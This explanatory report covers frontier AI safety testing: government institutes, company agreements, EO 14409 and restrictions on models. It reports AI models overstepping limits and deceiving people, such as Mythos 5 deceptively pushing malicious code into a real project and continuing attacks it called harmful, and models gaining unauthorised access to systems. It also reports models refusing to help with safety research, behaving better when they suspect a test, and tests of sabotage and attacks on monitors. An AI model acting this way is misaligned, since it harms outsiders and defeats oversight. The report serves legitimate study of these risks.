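# Public-Private Partnerships on Frontier AI Safety Standards and the Role of Nonprofit Research Institutes in Government

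## Who takes part in setting safety standards for frontier AI, and why do they need one another?

Safety standards for frontier AI are shared documents that describe how to measure or manage the dangers of the most capable AI models. Some are voluntary and others have the force of law. The companies that build the models usually help write them, alongside government bodies that test the models and outside research institutes, many of them nonprofits. These groups focus most on the risks that a model will help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, and that people will lose control of a model. They began working together this way in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two government institutes for testing such models. The European Union instead passed a law, the AI Act, but it also relies on companies and outside experts to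 work out the details.

### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) treats frontier models as the most capable "foundation models", which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many uses. The models that qualify keep changing, and newer ones have long since overtaken the report's examples from March 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, and many have based theirs on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold and explains that lawmakers use one because people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release.

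An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It may be a fixed list of questions with a scoring rule (a benchmark), a task that the model carries out on a computer, or a sustained attempt by experts to get past the model's refusals. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the company releases the model. A reassuring result doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have failed to draw it out. The UK government acknowledged this problem in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), where it said that evaluations are not pass/fail tests and ruled out declaring any system "safe". In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues still found no rigorous science of AI evaluation.

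A government institute is a state body that evaluates frontier models and researches their risks. Neither the British nor the American institute is an inspectorate. The UK government said at the outset that its institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions, and the US institute works through voluntary agreements. An independent evaluator is an organisation outside both the company and the government that examines the company's models or safety practices. Independent evaluators include both nonprofits and firms.

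These are the organisations that come up most often:

| Organisation | What it is |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US company that develops ChatGPT and the GPT models |
| Anthropic | The US company that develops the Claude models |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory, which develops the Gemini models |
| NIST | The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Commerce Department's measurement agency |
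| US institute | NIST's testing body for frontier models, founded as the AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in October 2026 |
| UK institute | The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has sat in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026 |
| EU AI Office | The part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
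| METR | A US nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and studies the risk of losing control of them |
| RAND | A US nonprofit that does policy research, much of it for government |
| MITRE | A US nonprofit that runs research centres for federal agencies |
| OpenMined | A nonprofit that writes software for analysing confidential data without exposing it |
| Scale | A US firm that supplies training data and tests for AI models |

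### Five things called a standard

People in this field use the word "standard" for five different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Measurement methods set out how to run a test or interpret its results. In October 2026, Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, through its partnership with the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. NIST also offers statistical advice in AI 800-3, where it argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse their results. Such methods do not establish what score is too high.

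Government guidelines recommend a practice without compelling anyone to follow it. For example, NIST took public comments on a draft about automated benchmarks until 31 March 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A later draft covers "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Comments on that draft close on 22 February 2027.

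Committees of companies, academics and officials write consensus technical standards by negotiating a text that all of them can accept. In the United States, the private sector traditionally leads this work, but NIST can still propose text. It plans to submit "zero drafts", which are preliminary texts written with help from interested parties, to the private bodies that run the formal process. In Europe, the corresponding work takes place in two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC.

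A company framework, or frontier safety framework, is a company's written policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which it updated in December 2025. A company can change its framework unless a law prevents it.

Codes tied to a law are the only one of the five backed, even indirectly, by a penalty. The main example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which was still out for consultation when Belfield wrote in September 2024 and was finalized in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A breach of the Act can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. By contrast, a company could run every test that NIST recommends, get alarming results, and have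 no obligations to anyone under the guideline itself.

### How the arrangements began

The best-known early test by an outside body took place before any government institute existed. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Californian nonprofit, early access to several versions of GPT-4 to test for "power-seeking", specifically the ability to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding traces on a server, and hiring a human through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website. In an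 exchange that became famous, the TaskRabbit worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

ARC found the models ineffective at replicating on their own, but the test conditions weaken that finding considerably. ARC could not fine-tune the model (give it extra training for the task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which handled longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the released version. The company therefore chose what ARC could see and also published the account of what ARC found. ARC's evaluation team later became a separate nonprofit, METR.

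In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment in its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), is testing before release, carried out "in part by independent experts". The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and researchers, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), help outsiders report flaws, mark AI-generated content, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. The fact sheet did not specify who would do the testing, what access they would have, or what would follow from a bad result. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* notes that the commitments were non-binding and covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at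 the time.

Governments claimed a role in testing frontier AI models in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had said that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". *UK AI Safety Summit* (Hughes, 2023) reports that 28 countries, including China, backed a general declaration on AI risks on the first day. A smaller group agreed on testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, but not China or any nonprofit. Under the agreement, developers remain responsible for testing their models and reducing the risks, while governments ensure that external evaluations happen before and after release, and work towards shared standards "in due course".

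Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, announced the American AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, saying, "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," as Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reports. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) asked the institute to facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, with help from academia, industry and civil society. The UK institute followed a day later. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April with £100 million, and by February 2024 it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The American institute started with much less money, and its budget was $10 million in March 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in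 November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Ideas spread quickly. The British founding paper listed "autonomously replicating" among the abilities the new institute meant to test for, some months after ARC had looked for the same ability in GPT-4.

### What each party has that the others lack

Companies control access to the models. Before release, a model typically sits on its developer's own computers, and nobody else can test it without permission. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute's research and evaluations would depend on access to frontier systems. Even after release, the public version may be the wrong one to test, since a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents reveals little about what information it could provide about them. Testers therefore benefit from versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which only the developer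 can supply. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, notes that developers frequently provide such versions. The companies also employ many of the engineers who know how the systems work, and the UK government planned from the start to borrow some of them on secondment.

Governments depend less on a developer's cooperation when it publishes its model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then download and test the model. In 2026, the US institute evaluated two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Governments need companies' cooperation most for closed models and for anything not yet released.

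Governments have classified information and legal power. Judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work requires knowing the right answer, which is classified in the most dangerous cases. This is why the UK government held that only governments could run national security evaluations. Officials can also carry information between rival companies when competition law and trade secrecy limit what those companies may tell one another directly. However, the people who run the tests often lack legal power. The UK institute, for example, cannot compel a company to act, though Parliament can. The EU AI Office is unusual because it can request information, run evaluations and seek penalties.

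Government testers have their own interests too. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute's remit includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Nonprofits have specialist methods and no AI model to sell. ARC, for example, tested GPT-4, and RAND researchers defined five levels of security for model weights, from basic precautions to defence against the most capable states. Belfield used that scale in 2024 to report that no company had reached the third level. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) includes plans for an industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of AI, and for ways to measure how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour by AI. A company has little reason to publish a comparison that might make it look bad. A nonprofit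 loses no sales by publishing one, though it still needs donors and needs the company to give it access.

AI companies have the staff and the models to test their own systems, and in 2023 most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside them. But the UK government said that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. Under the motto "trust but verify," Bommasani and colleagues likewise argue for using the industry's expertise while having somebody else check its safety claims.

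### What "partnership" means here

In road or hospital building, a public-private partnership is usually a long contract under which a private consortium finances and builds something, and the state or the users pay for it over decades. Frontier AI safety has no such arrangement. The company pays for the model, the government pays for its own testers, and they own nothing jointly. Existing partnerships are for examining AI, but Belfield has proposed a joint project to build it, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. That would be closer to a traditional public-private partnership.

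Some existing partnerships are ordinary research funding. In 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre on testing and evaluating AI. But money given to a nonprofit for AI work does not necessarily fund safety research. When NIST announced an agreement with MITRE on new AI centres, it said the aims were to remove barriers to innovation and make American companies more efficient.

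Other partnerships use a cooperative research and development agreement (15 U.S.C. 3710a), which allows a government laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint work but not to pay its partner. The US institute signed one with OpenMined in 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the institute will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, which lets researchers analyse information without seeing it. In principle, a government could then put sensitive questions to a company's model without revealing them to the company or seeing the model itself.

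The same kind of contract binds a much larger group, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society organisations that the US institute launched in February 2024. NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026 and widened its purpose to include investment and the adoption of AI. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists six task groups, including one for zero drafts on testing and one on chemical and biological security. Membership does not imply NIST's approval, and members may describe their role publicly only in set wording, which includes the statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium.

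None of these arrangements gives government testers access to unreleased models, so the institutes rely on voluntary agreements with individual developers. The US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations. What the public institutes can learn first-hand about closed models before release depends on what these agreements allow.

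## What do companies and governments agree to when a model is tested before release?

Companies and government institutes usually set out the terms of pre-deployment testing in a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what each side intends to do that courts generally do not enforce. Outsiders learn about these terms mostly from brief official announcements and the reports that institutes publish after testing.

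### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US memoranda in August 2024. According to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, they agreed to give the US institute access to new models both before and after public release. Access after release is useful because companies keep adjusting their models and safeguards, and users find new ways to get more out of them.

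By May 2026 both companies had renegotiated their agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who called the 2024 partnerships "ongoing" and said that they "reflect updated MOUs". NIST attributed the changes to directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and to America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. It did not list the changed clauses. In June 2025 Lutnick had presented the institute's new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the institute's core work, testing frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as largely unchanged.

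The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST also gave some purposes that have little to do with safety, such as helping officials understand the United States' position in international AI competition. Judging by the public evidence, the stated purposes have changed more since 2024 than the basic arrangement, in which companies give government testers early access to their models.

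According to Tom's Hardware, the five companies include every major US frontier lab. Amazon and Meta, which both signed the White House commitments in 2023, were not among the five.

Evaluators from other parts of the government may join the US institute's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that the institute convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where experts from other agencies can check a model's answers about weapons against secret information. When NIST announced the agreements, it did not name the agencies on the taskforce or say how many of the tests they had joined.

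NIST reported more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that companies had not released. It gave this total after describing evaluations both before and after release and did not say how many were of each kind, so the number of pre-deployment tests is unclear. It also did not say how often a company had changed a model as a result. ABC News reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't work out these figures themselves.

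### The British arrangements

The UK institute also depends on companies' consent. AISI says it had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, and in September 2025 it still called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". It added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and an agreement with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the day of the American announcement. The Microsoft agreement covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI.

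Some of this work goes beyond checking a finished model. In July 2026 AISI described early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. It has also tested how models behave when they have a chance to misbehave, which it considers a much harder scientific problem than finding out what they can do. For one such project, Anthropic supplied an unfinished version of Opus 4.5. AISI gave this and other models the role of coding assistants inside an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the unfinished Opus 4.5 and another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help with the research at all. A company may well want to know about such a fault before release, even though it endangers nobody directly.

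In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. They published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, and another of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. A company's agreement to early testing could therefore serve both governments. The institutes have continued to publish together occasionally, and in July 2026 they released a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

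The tests have changed a great deal since those first joint reports. In September 2024, AISI was sharing lessons from months of running benchmarks made up of hundreds of questions. By early 2026, it was testing seven models on two purpose-built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into over many steps. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and the institute needed harder tests.

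### One test, from access to publication

In November 2026 the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI supplied a version with its cyber safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. But this means the results don't describe the product the public uses, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear.

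Access can also include a model's written reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) could read all of this reasoning, rather than summaries, when they studied several companies' models for the UK institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. This helps testers distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that can but declines to.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a new range called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it with a security firm, SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many of the practices experts recommend to real companies, and its designers did not plant a weakness for the model to find, as they had in earlier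 ranges. A model could therefore succeed only by finding a way in that the designers had not intended.

The institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November. It also ran two older OpenAI models on the same range:

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
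| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

These results are weaker evidence about attacks on real companies than the perfect score suggests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the test shows a large increase in ability between model generations.

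Four days is short for this kind of work. Testers can run many copies of a model at once, but a single attempt may last most of a day or longer, which leaves little time to find a mistake in the setup and start again. A short test can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found in mid-2026 that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, which usually takes more time. NIST mentioned no minimum testing period when it announced the American agreements in May 2026, although Executive Order 14409 separately provides a 30-day window for models that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability.

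The company decides what to do with the findings. NIST uses the phrase "voluntary product improvements". In one reported case, the UK institute found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. This is probably the clearest practical benefit of testing before release, since such faults are much easier to repair while few people can exploit them.

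The finding on GPT-6.2 Astra concerned the model's general skill at hacking, so there was no single fault to repair. The institute said that its results supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, a rating OpenAI gave the model at launch. The government's testers provided an independent measurement, but OpenAI had set the threshold.

OpenAI launched the model around 18 November, within about a week of the end of the test. The institute published its results on 1 December, so for roughly two weeks customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra but could not read the British government's findings about it. The publication was detailed and included a full technical report, but readers still had to rely on OpenAI to learn how well the safeguards work when they are on, which is the question that matters most to the public.

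### No power to stop a release

None of these agreements gives the government power to stop a release. If an institute finds something alarming, it can tell the company and warn other parts of the government, and it may be able to publish, but the company decides whether to go ahead. Unlike a law, the agreements don't oblige anyone to keep taking part. The US institute had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, and Tom's Hardware noted that draft legislation to give it that standing had not passed.

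The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, so we can't infer from its results that it would have blocked the release if it could. A very capable model may be acceptable to release if its safeguards are good enough. Under the present agreements, the developer makes that judgement.

A company may be readier to hand over a model without safeguards, and to discuss its faults frankly, when testing is voluntary and the testers cannot penalise it. Voluntary testing has also survived at least one serious dispute between a company and the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still open in May, but Anthropic kept its testing agreement with the Commerce Department. This is only one case, and Anthropic has been unusually keen on outside testing, so it is weak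 evidence of what a reluctant company would do after a damaging result.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 one of the UK institute's own tests affected uninvolved people. The institute ran seven models 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent (a model working through a long task by itself) used its internet connection to act against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

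In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it used deception to seek approval for the code, which a human maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

#### Test conditions

The UK's AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, so they did not break out of their test environment. It did this, and switched off the developers' filters, to give the agents what a capable human attacker has. This was its standard practice for cyber tests at the time. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

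The institute had also made an error in the instructions for some runs, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the permitted scope. It had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone either, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. These errors don't fully explain the behavior, since an agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

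No one was watching the runs as they happened, either. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine. It then shut everything down within about an hour.

A company that hands over a model without safeguards relies on the tester to contain it, so it has good reason to ask for terms on internet access and on who monitors the test. The UK institute has since set itself stricter conditions. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. The NCSC helped, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. The institute also scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour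 it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Private testing has gone wrong in much the same way. On 30 July, days before the British disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces these to a misconfigured test environment, supplied by an outside organisation, in which the models should have had no internet connection.

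#### Responsibility for harm

If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged other people's computers, the victims could have blamed AISI, which designed the test and opened the connection, or Anthropic, which trained the model and allowed AISI to run it without filters. AISI accepted that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a "broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. Neither statement settles who would have paid for the damage. The Record listed liability and disclosure standards among the questions that this and similar incidents had raised.

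In practice, the UK institute took on the immediate duties itself. It notified GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and alert the users involved. It contacted others who were affected and published its account on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. This depended on the institute's willingness to report its own failure. An agreement could assign these duties in advance, set deadlines, and specify who compensates an outsider.

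#### Joint investigation

To find out why the model behaved as it did, the institute and Anthropic had to share records containing sensitive information. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted copies. They discussed their findings during the investigation but wrote separate analyses, which they published on 23 October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) is the British institute's analysis.

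Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident for that analysis with no connection to the real internet. They took a summary of what Mythos 5 had done so far, added evidence that its target was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue. Even with 16 such additions, the model continued the attack in every run they observed. When they asked it directly, it often said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 performed worst, but most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked. So a tester who only asks a model what it would do may get a falsely reassuring answer.

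Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both sides found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models but disagreed about why newer ones had done better. The possible explanations were better training and greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that such awareness might explain part of the improvement in one recent model, Opus 5.5. This matters for all pre-deployment testing because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass and then behave badly in use. If Anthropic had investigated alone, the public might have heard only one interpretation.

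The institute's researchers suspected that Mythos 5's safety training had worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They could not check this because they had access to the model and its reasoning, but not to detailed information about how Anthropic trained it.

The institute has also given the transcripts to METR for an independent review. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR covering the separate incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

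## Who controls government testing in the United States?

Until June 2026, the US institute was the federal government's main tester of frontier models. It is part of NIST, a civilian measurement agency, and has never had power over companies. That summer, President Trump moved the most important decisions to security agencies and his own staff. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, now makes the final decision on which models need special handling. The Treasury and several White House offices also have larger roles than NIST. The US institute still tests models, but the public learns much less about what it finds.

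### A small office under pressure

The institute's first renaming, in June 2025, removed "safety" from its name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the change to reflect a move away from AI safety and towards rapid growth of the technology, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The second renaming, in October 2026, probably had more to do with vocabulary than with policy. It followed the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump used to make federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

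In November 2026, ABC News put the institute's budget at $10 million a year, the same as in March 2024 and about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Good tests take a lot of staff time. The British cyber range, for example, took months of work. The American institute can borrow experts from other agencies, which partly makes up for its smaller budget, but those agencies have other priorities.

OpenAI, one of the companies that the federal testing institute tests, published a blueprint on 2 June that proposed strengthening the institute and passing a federal law to override state AI laws (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI would rather answer to one government than to many, so it had something to gain from a capable federal body.

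The institute has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired Collin Burns in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a summer 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, mentions the recent departures of Fall and Paul Christiano and calls the institute sidelined and short of money and talent.

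In June 2026, administration officials told the institute to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on anonymous sources quoted by *The Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, as one of those officials. The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented a new executive order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

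The halt was only partial. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British came out in July, and NIST has continued to issue draft guidelines. Outsiders most miss the reports on unreleased American models, which nobody else in the US government is publishing. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. ABC News found in November that publication still hadn't resumed, five months into a pause linked to an order with a 60-day deadline.

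### What Executive Order 14409 changed

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026, after weeks of argument within the administration about how strict it should be. Much of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences, and the rules on frontier models are in a single section. Under that section, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to set up a testing process.

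They first had to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination, and the order lists the officials the director should consult, none of them from NIST. NIST helps design the process but may not help set the threshold.

| Body | Role under the order |
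|---|---|
| NSA | Helps lead the design of the benchmark and framework; its director makes the determination on covered models |
| Treasury | Helps lead the design; leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws |
| CISA | Helps lead the design; advises the NSA's director |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the design and advises the NSA's director |
| President's science adviser | Advises on the design and advises the NSA's director |
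| NIST, including the US institute | Advises on the design |

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA's director only sets the threshold or also rules on individual models. Under either reading, a security agency makes a decision that no federal body had made before.

The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is likely to be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company can also work with the government to choose those partners, which might include banks or electricity companies. They get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers have the same tool.

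Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the model goes to partners, although news reports often describe it as a window before public release, which may come much later. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer the government a week and still be within the framework. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo.

The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The government could therefore describe its testing framework as voluntary and still restrict a model using other legal powers, as it did within weeks.

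The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. For such models, the government still depends on the US institute's agreements with individual developers, which are also voluntary.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, points to further gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding. If the process works as planned, federal systems will also hold sensitive details about the most capable models, which would make those systems an attractive target for spies.

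Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. These agencies are therefore customers as well as testers. They have a strong reason to find out what a model can do, and probably more expertise in hacking than any civilian office. But an agency that breaks into foreign networks may see a model's skill at hacking as an asset, and may be less interested in whether ordinary users are safe from it.

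### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August, officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. It was unclear that day whether the text was final. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only potential participants would see the details.

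Very little is known about the contents beyond what the executive order required, which was a way to decide which models qualify and a review of up to 30 days. The public doesn't know how high the threshold is, who carries out the tests, what happens if a company disputes the result, or whether a company that joins can later leave.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Its tasks may draw on classified knowledge of how to attack particular systems, and a developer that knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. These reasons apply much less to the review procedure. The government could publish the length of the review, the agencies involved and the route for appeals without helping attackers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary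 rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the administration's reason was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else.

### How voluntary is it?

#### The suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had just gone on general release. Forlini describes the directive as export controls, which normally restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, but writes that it effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on stronger security, and access resumed after weeks of negotiation.

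The directive was not voluntary in any ordinary sense. The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as "requiring" Anthropic to suspend access, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. The directive did not contradict the order's disclaimer, because the government's power to issue it did not come from the order. But it showed other developers that the government could require them to suspend access to a model that worried it.

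#### The request to OpenAI

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Axios' source, the offices asked because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos. Lutnick also wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the new model.

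OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July.

OpenAI could presumably have refused, but the government had just taken its main rival's best models off the market. Fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation, however, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension. A company may also welcome government involvement if it expects to take the blame for a disaster later.

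#### Approval of customers

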